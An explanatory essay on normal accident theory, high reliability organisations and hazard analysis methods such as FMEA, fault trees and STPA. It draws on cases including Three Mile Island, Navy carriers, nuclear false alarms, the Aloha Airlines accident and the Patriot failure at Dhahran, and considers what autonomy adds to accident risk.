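# How far safety reviews and operating procedures prevent accidents in complex autonomous systems

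## Why complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents that nobody foresaw

Normal accident theory is an account of why some hazardous technologies have serious accidents even when the people who design and run them take great care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979, and he set it out in full in a 1984 book. The builders and operators of nuclear plants, aircraft, weapons and driverless cars all rely on safety reviews and operating procedures, but Perrow thought that in one class of system these measures would sometimes fail however well people carried them out. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, his 1981 article, describes the common belief that better training, equipment or design can prevent accidents, and that safety systems can contain the effects of any that still happen.

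### The terms

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts for some period without a person approving each action. A household thermostat is a simple example. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that an owner who goes out doesn't learn whether the thermostat did what he intended until he comes home.

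A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions outside it are unfavourable. A car with worn brakes is a hazard even on an empty road, because it may not stop in time if a child steps out. Perrow uses "accident" only for events that damage a system so badly that it cannot go on working. Talking About Organizations explains that he contrasts this with an "incident", in which a shutdown or some other remedy saves the system and normal work can resume. A kettle that boils dry has an incident if its cut-out switch trips in time, and an accident if it melts.

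A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. Plumbing and wiring do separate jobs in a house, but a slow leak under the bath can drip onto a junction box and put out the kitchen lights, and the person checking the fuse box has no reason to think of the bath. *When accidents are normal* quotes Perrow's description of components interacting "outside the normal production sequence". In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow contrasts this with a linear system, the assembly line, where a breakdown halfway along does not interact unexpectedly with anything else.

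A system is tightly coupled when one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack, and few substitutes, available to stop it. Cars driving nose to tail on a motorway are tightly coupled because, if one driver brakes suddenly, the driver behind has almost no time to react. A gap of a hundred metres would loosen the coupling by giving that driver more time to brake.

In a system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, several small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Many other accidents are plain component failures, as when a tyre bursts and the car leaves the road, which any engineer could have predicted. Perrow's everyday example of a system accident is someone who misses an important appointment. The coffee pot has cracked on the stove, and making coffee another way takes time. In the rush he locks his keys inside, and a friend has the spare. The buses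 are on strike, and the taxis that had seemed like a substitute are all taken because of the strike. Any one of these problems would have been a nuisance, but together they make him miss the appointment.

Perrow's definition of a normal accident is narrower than popular use suggests. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he reserves the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. He therefore excludes both Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Scharre includes Fukushima because the earthquake and the flood that followed hit both the plant's grid power and its backup generators. If Perrow is right, the two most famous nuclear disasters since his book are not evidence for his theory, which then rests more heavily on Three Mile Island.

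### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

In a reactor of this type, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top of it opens if the pressure gets too high. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began in the non-nuclear part of the plant.

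At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 per cent power, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. The probable trigger was water that had leaked into the air lines controlling a filtering unit's valves, a fault that had occurred at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Heat built up in the reactor's water, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. At eight seconds, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6 per cent of the earlier heat, so the core continued to need water.

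The emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator noticed that they were running. But a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed, so no water reached the steam generators, and they boiled dry in under two minutes. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Staff had closed the valves two days earlier for a routine test and may never have reopened them, though investigators could not rule out that someone closed them by mistake later.

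The more serious fault was in the relief valve. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for it to close, but it stuck open. The panel light showed whether power was reaching the valve to open it, not whether the valve was open. The power had gone off, so the operators thought the valve was shut while cooling water poured out of it. The light worked as designed, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to measure, so Scharre is wrong to describe it as malfunctioning.

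Two minutes into the accident, the pressure dropped sharply, and two large pumps correctly and automatically began to force about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The staff had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be much harder to control. They also used its level to judge how much water was over the core. The plant had no instrument to measure that directly, since the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. They did not know that steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer as the core ran short of water.

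Eight minutes into the accident, someone discovered that the feedwater lines were blocked, and an operator opened their valves. Investigators later judged that this delay did not significantly affect the outcome, except by distracting people who already had about a hundred alarms to deal with. Meanwhile, evidence accumulated that the relief valve was open. The drain pipe below it reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water on the floor of the containment building. Shortly after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water, and by 5:41 the operators had switched off all four to protect them. Nobody closed the backup valve next to the relief valve until 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. Full emergency cooling did not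 resume for almost another hour, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

The radiation that escaped from Three Mile Island did little harm. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict on Three Mile Island that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". This seems right about the water level in the core, since nobody had fitted a gauge. It is harder to accept for the rest, because one light for a closed valve was in plain view and the temperature of the drain pipe was well above the figure in a written procedure. Investigators blamed the training, and the NRC lists personnel error alongside design deficiencies and component failures. Losing a third of the coolant took about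 100 minutes, not the 13 seconds that Scharre gives. The first faults came too fast for anyone to intervene, but after that the operators had well over an hour in which closing one valve would have stopped the leak. They didn't understand what was happening, so complexity explains more of this accident than speed does.

### Perrow's grid

Perrow places systems on a chart whose axes run from linear to complex interactions and from loose to tight coupling. The axes have no units, so a system's position is a matter of judgement.

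| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Post offices | Universities |

Normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where trouble is hard to understand and spreads quickly. A dam can fail fast, but it isn't complex in this sense, because engineers know what happens when it fails. In a university, a decision in one department can cause unexpected trouble in another, but the coupling is loose enough that there is usually a term or two to sort it out. *Normal Accidents*, a note by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, applies the same test to medicine and concludes that many health care organisations are complex enough to qualify, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

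### The argument

Perrow's reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. In any large system parts fail and people make mistakes, whatever the quality of the design and the staff.
2. In an interactively complex system some combinations of small failures have effects that the designers did not plan for, and there are too many combinations to examine in advance.
3. Operators who face such a combination cannot readily see what is happening, so they are likely to act on a wrong explanation.
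4. In a tightly coupled system the trouble spreads before they can correct themselves.
5. Extra safeguards are also parts of the system, and they add interactions of their own.

Therefore, given enough time, some combination will get past every safeguard and cause an accident.

Simple counting supports the second premise. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible sets of three. Most are harmless, but nobody can know which without checking, and there are too many to check. For the fifth premise, Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The premise shows only that a safeguard can do harm, so whether a particular safeguard does more harm than good has to be judged case by case.

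Complex, tightly coupled systems also make it hard to decide who should be in charge. Because interactions are unpredictable, the people on the spot must be free to act at once on their own judgement, but tight coupling means that one operator's actions change the next one's task, so somebody at the centre has to control them all. *Book Review*, an assessment of Perrow's book, describes these requirements as hard for any organisation to reconcile, since arrangements that serve one tend to damage the other. At Three Mile Island, operators made mistakes on the same morning both by obeying a central rule and by relying on their own judgement. They followed the rule never to let the pressurizer fill, in a situation that the rule's writers had not imagined. They also set aside the written rule about the drain pipe, which was correct, because they knew the pipe had been running hot for some time.

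Accidents can be inevitable in the long run and still be rare. If a plant has a chance *p* of an accident each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, a single plant has about a 1 per cent chance of an accident in ten years, while a hundred such plants have a 63 per cent chance of at least one between them over the same period. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, states that "normal" does not mean frequent.

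The formula applies equally to a kitchen ladder, though, since any steady risk above zero eventually produces an accident. Perrow's distinctive claim is that no amount of safety work can reduce the risk, *p*, to zero in complex, tightly coupled systems. Scharre adds that designers often cannot predict the rate of accidents, because a calculation based on known failures leaves out combinations that nobody has thought of. The theory is therefore hard to test, since it doesn't predict how often such accidents will happen and a long period without one doesn't refute it. Perrow nonetheless argued that society should abandon existing nuclear plants because an accident could do so much harm. Advocates of high reliability theory disagree with him, pointing to organisations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents. Systems engineers disagree too. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*,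 for example, calls his view "unnecessarily pessimistic".

### What autonomy adds

Scharre holds that people keep control of an autonomous system by predicting what it will do and correcting it when it does something else, but autonomy can weaken both abilities.

The faster a system acts, the less time people have to correct its failures. A driver who must seize the wheel of a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed has, in Scharre's words, "merely the illusion of control". In Perrow's terms, speed tightens the coupling. The operators at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to find the open valve. If the plant had been a machine that acts many times a minute, they would have needed to find it in seconds. Scharre measures a weapon's risk mainly by the damage it could do before anyone stops it.

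Opaque systems are hard to predict. Scharre reports that even rigorously tested software may contain 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, with over 20 million lines, would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Systems that learn from data are even harder to predict, because nobody writes their rules. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, researchers showed image-recognition networks patterns that look like static or wavy lines to a person, and the networks classified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The same networks were about as good as people at identifying ordinary pictures, but that accuracy was little guide to where or how they would fail.

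Every machine of a type runs the same software, so they all share its flaws. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent components or safeguards fail for one shared reason. Scharre argues that humans are less exposed to this because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. A fleet of autonomous machines can fail less often than human crews and still cause a far larger accident.

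A person at the controls is not always the safer choice. The automatic pumps at Three Mile Island worked correctly, and the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left them running. Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may well outperform people under normal operating conditions, but he worries about conditions that the programmers did not expect.

### Three groups of measures

Organisations use three kinds of measures against such accidents. Reviews before deployment include hazard searches, testing, and approval by someone in authority. Design precautions include backup parts, automatic shutdowns, and limits on how fast or how far the system can act. Operating procedures cover training, checklists, supervision, and fault reporting.

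US regulators and plant owners strengthened safety measures after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of changes includes the use of risk assessment to find weak points, more reliable relief valves, and new operator training. Perrow, writing two years after the accident, called the first of the industry's changes "useful, if minor, steps".

Safeguards depend on one another. Three Mile Island had a backup valve in case the relief valve stuck, and a procedure for closing the backup valve when the drain pipe reached 130°F. But a slight valve leak had kept the pipe at nearly 200°F for some time before the accident, and the plant had gone on operating. By the morning of 28 March, the operators no longer took a hot pipe as a warning.

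## The dispute over whether such accidents can be prevented

The hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island was a warning that the operators had learned to ignore. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that unheeded warnings had preceded all of them. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, observes that most later research has kept Turner's premise. If a disaster gives warning, someone could in principle have prevented it, and researchers must explain why nobody acted. Perrow rejected the premise for normal accidents, arguing that the small faults that combine to cause them look just like the many that do no harm, so people can pick them out only afterwards.

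### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

High reliability theory is the view that some organisations run hazardous systems with very few accidents, through identifiable habits and structures. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it from fieldwork they began in 1984. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* lists nuclear power stations, electricity networks, air traffic control and aircraft carriers among their research subjects.

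*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) accepts that Perrow's view seems well grounded in experience and sets out to explain the exceptions. The researchers followed two US Navy carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, through training and across the Pacific. The setting looks unpromising for safety, since aircraft land on a short, moving deck close to fuelled planes and live bombs. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, almost all of them leave within about forty months, and half the officers change every year.

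Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck has a duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Sailors are not punished if they are wrong, and are often publicly congratulated if they are right. Perrow had doubted that an organisation could combine central control with freedom for the people on the spot, but the carriers seemed to manage it by switching between the two. Although their formal hierarchy was steep, officers planned the next day's flights by arguing until they agreed, and rarely needed an order from above.

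Crew members also check each other constantly. An aircraft lands by hooking a cable, and teams below deck must set four engines so that the cable gives way at the right rate for that aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can pull the hook off, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll over the end of the deck into the sea. The teams work in different compartments, and up to a dozen people elsewhere on the ship listen as the settings go out. Experienced listeners react mainly to anything that departs from routine.

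Rochlin and colleagues argue that even the rapid crew turnover helps. Nearly everyone is teaching a newcomer while learning a new job, so people keep re-examining procedures that a settled crew would take for granted. Long-serving petty officers carry experience from ship to ship. The Navy is slow to change its equipment and replaces a proven method only after some unit has shown in the field that another is better.

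The study's best numbers are for the landing cables. In April 1987 the *Enterprise* reached 250,000 landings, or about a million engine settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew members thought the whole fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one serious error per million settings. At that rate, a ship has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million settings without a serious error, so the *Enterprise*'s clean record would not be unusual. The Navy kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so the figures don't show how often the cross-checks prevented a crash.

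The *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego around this time. Rochlin and colleagues thought that a difficult exercise, which combined parts of two usually separate ones, might have contributed. They also saw a carrier lose two weeks of its training period to save money, and judged that this visibly raised the risks to people and equipment. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, points out that the original studies examined subunits that did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. Flight operations are only one of a carrier's tasks, and navigation is another.

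Naval flying became much safer over the decades. Flight Safety Australia cites Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals, not losses per flight, and aircraft and landing equipment changed greatly over that period. Good habits may have contributed to the decline, but the figures can't show how much.

### Whether the habits would work elsewhere

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the Berkeley team chose its organisations for their good safety records. Such a study can't show that the habits these organisations share made them safe, because organisations with many accidents might have the same habits.

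The chosen organisations were also unusual. La Porte and Consolini, in a 1991 article that Leveson and colleagues quote, wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and work with stable technical processes. Perrow was concerned with cases where people do not know how the parts will interact, so evidence from people who do know is a weak answer to him. The 1987 carrier study, however, reported that nobody on or off the ship could know the content and order of every task. Both descriptions may be true, since a crew can understand each machine thoroughly without anyone understanding the system as a whole, which is the subject of Perrow's argument.

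Air traffic control's good safety record has a simpler explanation. Leveson and colleagues point out that its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector can affect the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Rochlin and colleagues had themselves written that controllers stay far from the limits of safe operation by keeping to fixed rules such as five-mile gaps. If this explains the record, air traffic control is not a counterexample to Perrow, because loosening the coupling is what made it safer.

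Giving a sailor the right to stop a landing also works because the sky at sea is nearly empty, so a pilot can almost always break off an approach safely. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with a busy airport, where pilots who broke off their landings have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Each pilot made a reasonable decision but could not see the rest of the traffic. Giving front-line workers the power to act works best where one action is plainly safe, which is not the case in many systems.

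Safety also competed with few other goals on the carriers that the team observed, because they were training in peacetime and could cancel flights in bad weather. Most organisations must deliver a product or meet a deadline. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA's managers told staff that safety came first, but the agency also gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

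According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, some scholars have proposed high reliability organisations as a model for managing autonomous weapons. The evidence from aircraft carriers gives that idea limited support, because operators of a weapon that learns from data are unlikely to have near-complete technical knowledge of it or decades of experience with an unchanged design.

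### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The American political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons and warning systems. His cases included the alerts during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 and the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber at Thule, Greenland, in 1968. According to teaching slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, he initially believed that a serious nuclear accident in the United States was very unlikely, that backups gave complex systems enough protection, and that organisations learned by trial and error. The evidence led him to revise all three beliefs.

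On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated an attack when a satellite came over the horizon in the direction of Cuba, so a real object appeared at the same time as the simulated missile. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* recounts that the operators reported a nuclear attack under way and calculated that the missile would land on Tampa, Florida. Officials worked out what had gone wrong only after no explosion came. Either event alone would have been routine, so the incident closely matches Perrow's description. Accounts of such incidents differ in detail, and where they conflict the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation follows Sagan, because he gives original sources for every incident.

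In 1979, training data entered the US missile-warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed in a ground station, and the United States took the first steps towards retaliating against a nonexistent Soviet attack. *Machine Failing* treats this as a coincidence that people would have found hard to predict. Downer argues that the same normal accident is very unlikely to happen twice, because so many other combinations of events are possible. The exact combination in 1979 was new, but simulated data had already been mistaken for a real attack in 1962. Anyone who had studied the earlier alarm could have asked how to keep training data out of live warning systems.

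Sagan concluded that only chance had kept some accidents and near misses in the United States from becoming catastrophes. He was more pessimistic than Perrow, and the UNESP slides list four reasons: the harms of strict discipline, conflicts of interest, constraints on learning, and the difficulty of measuring safety. The 1979 alarm illustrates the constraints on learning.

Leveson and colleagues reply that in more than sixty years no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. They add that a reader could take Sagan's near misses as proof either of good luck or of a robust, well-defended system. The absence of a detonation does little to decide between these readings. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1 per cent a year, and the years were independent, there would still have been a 55 per cent chance of sixty years without one. Only a yearly chance above about 5 per cent would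 be hard to reconcile with the record.

The reply also covers only part of the danger, because it addresses only accidental detonation. The false alarms of 1962 and 1979 could have led to a deliberate launch against an attack that was not happening. Such alarms go back at least to 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, a US institute that publishes declassified documents, people quickly recognised that report as false. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden counts at least four later incidents, beginning in the late 1970s, in which one side or the other prepared to launch because of a false alarm.

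Sagan's reading of the Moorestown false alarm is more convincing. Officials recognised the alarm as false when the predicted explosion did not happen, and a safeguard that works only after the expected time of impact offers little protection.

### Objections to Perrow's categories

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised normal accident theory in several articles from the 1990s on. According to Downer, Hopkins complained that the theory applies to few accidents, does little to help prevent them, and leaves it open to dispute which accidents are normal. Hopkins also called it "unashamedly technological determinist" because it attributes accidents to the structure of the technology rather than to what owners, designers and operators do. In *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Le Coze agrees that the theory gives too little weight to the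 social causes of accidents.

Downer defends Perrow on the first two points, arguing that a category of accidents can be real even if it is small, and that it is useful to know that some accidents can be prevented only by not building the system.

The complaint about classification is harder to answer. Rochlin and colleagues name four disasters they think meet Perrow's criteria: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and the chemical releases at Seveso and Bhopal. Perrow excluded Chernobyl and, according to Downer, Bhopal. Even Three Mile Island is open to doubt, because the earlier leaks into the air lines and the hot drain pipe were warnings of the kind Turner described.

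Leveson and colleagues find that Perrow's chart matches accident records poorly. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the chart's most dangerous corner but have had few accidents, while mining is relatively low on the chart and has always been dangerous. They also cite oil refineries and chemical plants, because Perrow put manufacturing among the safer systems. That example is unfair to him, since his book analyses the chemical industry separately as a source of normal accidents.

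Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different hazards. A factory that makes toxic chemicals is more dangerous than one that makes teddy bears, even if its production line is simpler. Leveson and colleagues ask "likelihood of what?" because the chart gives only the likelihood of an accident, without specifying what kind.

Leveson and colleagues also think that Perrow was wrong to give a whole industry one position on the chart, because engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design will be. He put space missions in the complex, tightly coupled corner, but spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. He may have been misled by US nuclear power, where most plants followed one basic design for political reasons. Loosely coupled designs are usually somewhat less efficient, so builders don't always want them. Perrow concluded that society should abandon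 nuclear plants, but because designs can differ, Leveson and colleagues would ask which reactor design someone proposes to build.

Leveson and colleagues' most important objection is that Perrow and the Berkeley team both confuse reliability with safety, because both assume that accidents begin with something failing. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions, whereas safety is freedom from unacceptable losses.

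NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs, software and engines all worked as specified. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. More reliable parts would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would affect each other.

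The lander accident is awkward for high reliability theory, which relies on each person and part performing consistently. It is less of a problem for Perrow's theory. His definition of an accident requires a failure, but he could drop that requirement and keep most of the theory, because its central idea is that parts interact in ways nobody planned, as they clearly did in the lander.

### When well-founded knowledge is wrong

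Downer argues that accidents can be inevitable for a reason other than complexity. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet as it flew between two Hawaiian islands. One flight attendant died and 65 people were injured, but the pilots managed to land.

Boeing's designers allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches. They divided the aircraft's metal skin into panels ten inches square, with straps around them to stop a tear from spreading. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around the rivets but believed, from laboratory experiments and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft, that none could grow to 40 inches between inspections. On the Aloha aircraft, salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of metal and corroded them. Many small cracks along a row of rivets then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to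 stop.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by an engineering belief that is logical and well founded but wrong. Engineers always have to extrapolate from tests to real use, and no test can guarantee that the extrapolation is correct. He contrasts such accidents with Perrow's.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Small failures that combine | A well-founded belief that is wrong |
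| **Most likely in** | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| **Chance of the same accident again** | Very low | High |
| **What engineers learn** | Little that is new | That an accepted design principle is wrong |

Downer holds that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the Aloha accident. US investigators called the airline's maintenance programme deficient, though the airline objected that it had met every official requirement. Better maintenance might have saved this aircraft, but the inspection schedule relied on a mistaken belief about how fast cracks grow, so an airline could follow the schedule perfectly and still miss the danger. The whole industry shared this belief, which is why one accident of this kind can be followed by others.

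### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

*Machine Failing* argues that both theories begin too late, because they deal with how armed forces operate a system after it arrives. By then, contractors have made many of the decisions that affect safety. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

Military software usually follows a waterfall model, in which developers fix the requirements first, then design, build, test and deliver the product. Users comment near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents through confusing controls, hazards that developers overlook but a user would have noticed, and known faults that remain because it is too late to redesign the system. A psychologist who tested an early control panel for the Patriot, a US air defence system, recalled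 that even an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it.

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot system failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error in software by the contractor Raytheon. The longer the computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles. A missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 500 metres in a third of a second, so a timing error of that size makes the computer search in the wrong place.

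Technical specialists knew about the fault and had already written a software patch. They gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for long periods without restarting it, but soldiers in the field did.

Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, which is consistent with Perrow's categories because one well-understood fault was enough to cause it. He goes too far in adding that the Army could not have prevented it by improving its organisation. Soldiers could have told the specialists how long they kept the computers running, and the specialists could have told the soldiers to restart them at set intervals until the patch arrived. High reliability theorists recommend paying close attention to how people actually use equipment, and doing so might have saved 28 lives in this case.

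Ding tests his theory on four other cases. Three are accidents: a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot missile system attacked friendly aircraft in 2003, and a destroyer collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The fourth is the Kabul airlift of 2021, which used software that developers had built in short cycles with frequent advice from its users. Ding finds that this approach reduced the safety risks. Case studies like these can show how a purchasing method contributed to an accident, but not how much it raises the risk, because that would require counting the systems that armed forces bought in the same way and used without trouble.

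### Which claims can be tested

A record without accidents can't refute Perrow's claim that an accident will happen eventually. Other scholars have tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how long a system has been operating. Perrow rejected this, arguing that complexity and coupling do not depend on time.

Perrow also claimed that complex, tightly coupled systems are more prone to system accidents than others. This claim is testable, but complexity and coupling are hard to measure fairly. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred both properties from a rough idea of how often each system had accidents. If someone classes air traffic control as simple because it has a good safety record, the classification will match the record even if the theory is wrong. Perrow suggested defining the properties more rigorously and testing the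 scheme on new systems. Leveson and colleagues would also score the engineering of each design instead of its whole industry. The scorers would have to finish before looking at the accident records, and then compare only systems with similar hazards.

High reliability theory has its own circularity. If an organisation qualifies by having a good safety record, it is true by definition that such organisations have few accidents. The claim worth testing is that their habits cause the good record. The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe reduced these habits to five:

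- treating small failures as signs of larger problems
- resisting simple explanations
- watching closely how the work is really done
- preparing to recover from errors
- letting the people with the most expertise decide

*High reliability organizations* suggests that researchers could assess organisations on this list of habits before a serious failure occurs. They could then check whether high scorers later have fewer accidents than similar organisations with low scores. Without that comparison, a list drawn from successful organisations remains a plausible guess about why they succeeded.

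Rochlin and colleagues did make one testable prediction. The Soviet Navy was then fitting out a large new carrier, and they expected it to need several training periods of two or three years each, and probably to lose lives, before it could approach Western levels of activity. They thought safe flying at sea depends on experience that a navy cannot buy along with a carrier. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, before the prediction could be properly tested.

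Downer's theory is easier to check, since accident investigators already record whether engineers knew of a cause at the time. If he is right, surprises like the Aloha accident should be most common in new designs and become rarer the longer a design has been in service. Commercial aviation would be a good field in which to test this because it has many flights and detailed investigations, while nuclear command systems would be a poor one because there are few of them and a single failure could be catastrophic.

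## Hazard analysis and the written safety case

Perrow's argument depends on small failures combining in too many ways for anyone to examine in advance. Safety engineers agree that they can't check every combination, but they try to find the dangerous ones. A hazard analysis is a structured search, before an accident, for ways a system could cause harm. The reviewer reads the design documents and talks to the people who built the machine or will use it, then lists the hazards, with the causes of each and the measures against it. A safety case is the written argument that those measures are enough.

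### Looking for parts that could fail

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a system's components. The analyst writes down what each component is for and asks how it could fail, why, and with what effect on the whole system. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied FMEA to an automatic braking system for cars, which uses radar and a camera to detect obstacles, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. A software defect in the brake-pressure calculation, for example, could make the car brake for no reason and cause a crash.

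The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplies the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. This can mislead, because a catastrophic failure that scores 5 for severity and 1 for each of the others gets 5, while a moderate one that scores 3 on all three gets 27. Engineers normally give higher detectability scores to faults that are harder to detect, but Sulaman and colleagues print a scale that does the reverse, which would push hidden faults down the list.

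FMEA considers one cause at a time, so analysts often add a fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event. For example, a car does not brake for a stopped lorry if its controller fails, its brakes fail, or its radar and camera both fail and it can't detect the lorry. Suppose each sensor fails on one trip in 1,000, and the controller and the brakes each fail on one trip in 100,000. If these failures are independent, both sensors fail together on one trip in a million, and automatic braking is unavailable on about 21 trips in a million. But if wet snow, which this tree leaves out, covers both sensors on one trip in 10,000, the figure rises to about 121, and snow causes most of the failures.

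### Looking for unsafe commands

A Tupolev airliner ran off a Moscow runway in 2012 even though, according to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), its parts worked as their designers intended. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which use engine power to brake, until switches on the wheels registered the aircraft's weight. A soft landing in a crosswind did not trigger the switches. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into an embankment.

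Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this kind. Older methods assume that a component behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole system. She and Thomas accept that this assumption was accurate enough for electromechanical machines, but say it is not for systems full of software. STPA looks for unsafe commands, whatever their cause. Its four steps would run as follows for automatic braking.

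1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the car gets too close to an object to stop in time. "Brake failure" would be wrong here, because it is only one possible cause of the hazard.
2. Draw the control loops. The controller sends commands to the brakes, and the sensors report back. From these reports the controller forms what Thomas (2024) calls its process model, a set of beliefs about the road and the car.
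3. List the unsafe commands, using four standard types.
4. Find out why the controller might give each unsafe command, or why the brakes might not carry out a safe one.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller does not brake for a stopped lorry |
| Given when it causes harm | The controller brakes hard on an empty motorway with another car close behind |
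| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller brakes when the lorry is already too close |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes while the car is still heading for the lorry |

The last type leads to a hazard in which no component fails. Suppose the designers let drivers cancel automatic braking by pressing the pedal, so that the car never overrides the driver. The car begins to brake for a lorry, and the startled driver touches the pedal lightly. The controller treats this as the driver taking over and releases the brakes. The driver, who has just felt the car slow down, assumes that it is still braking automatically. The car hits the lorry, although the sensors, software, pedal and brakes have all worked as specified.

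A fault tree built from component failures has no branch for this crash. An analyst could add one, but only after thinking of the crash, whereas STPA requires someone to ask why the controller might release the brakes too soon. The designers might then make the car keep braking unless the driver is braking hard. They would have to analyze that change too, because it would stop a driver from cancelling a false alarm with a light touch.

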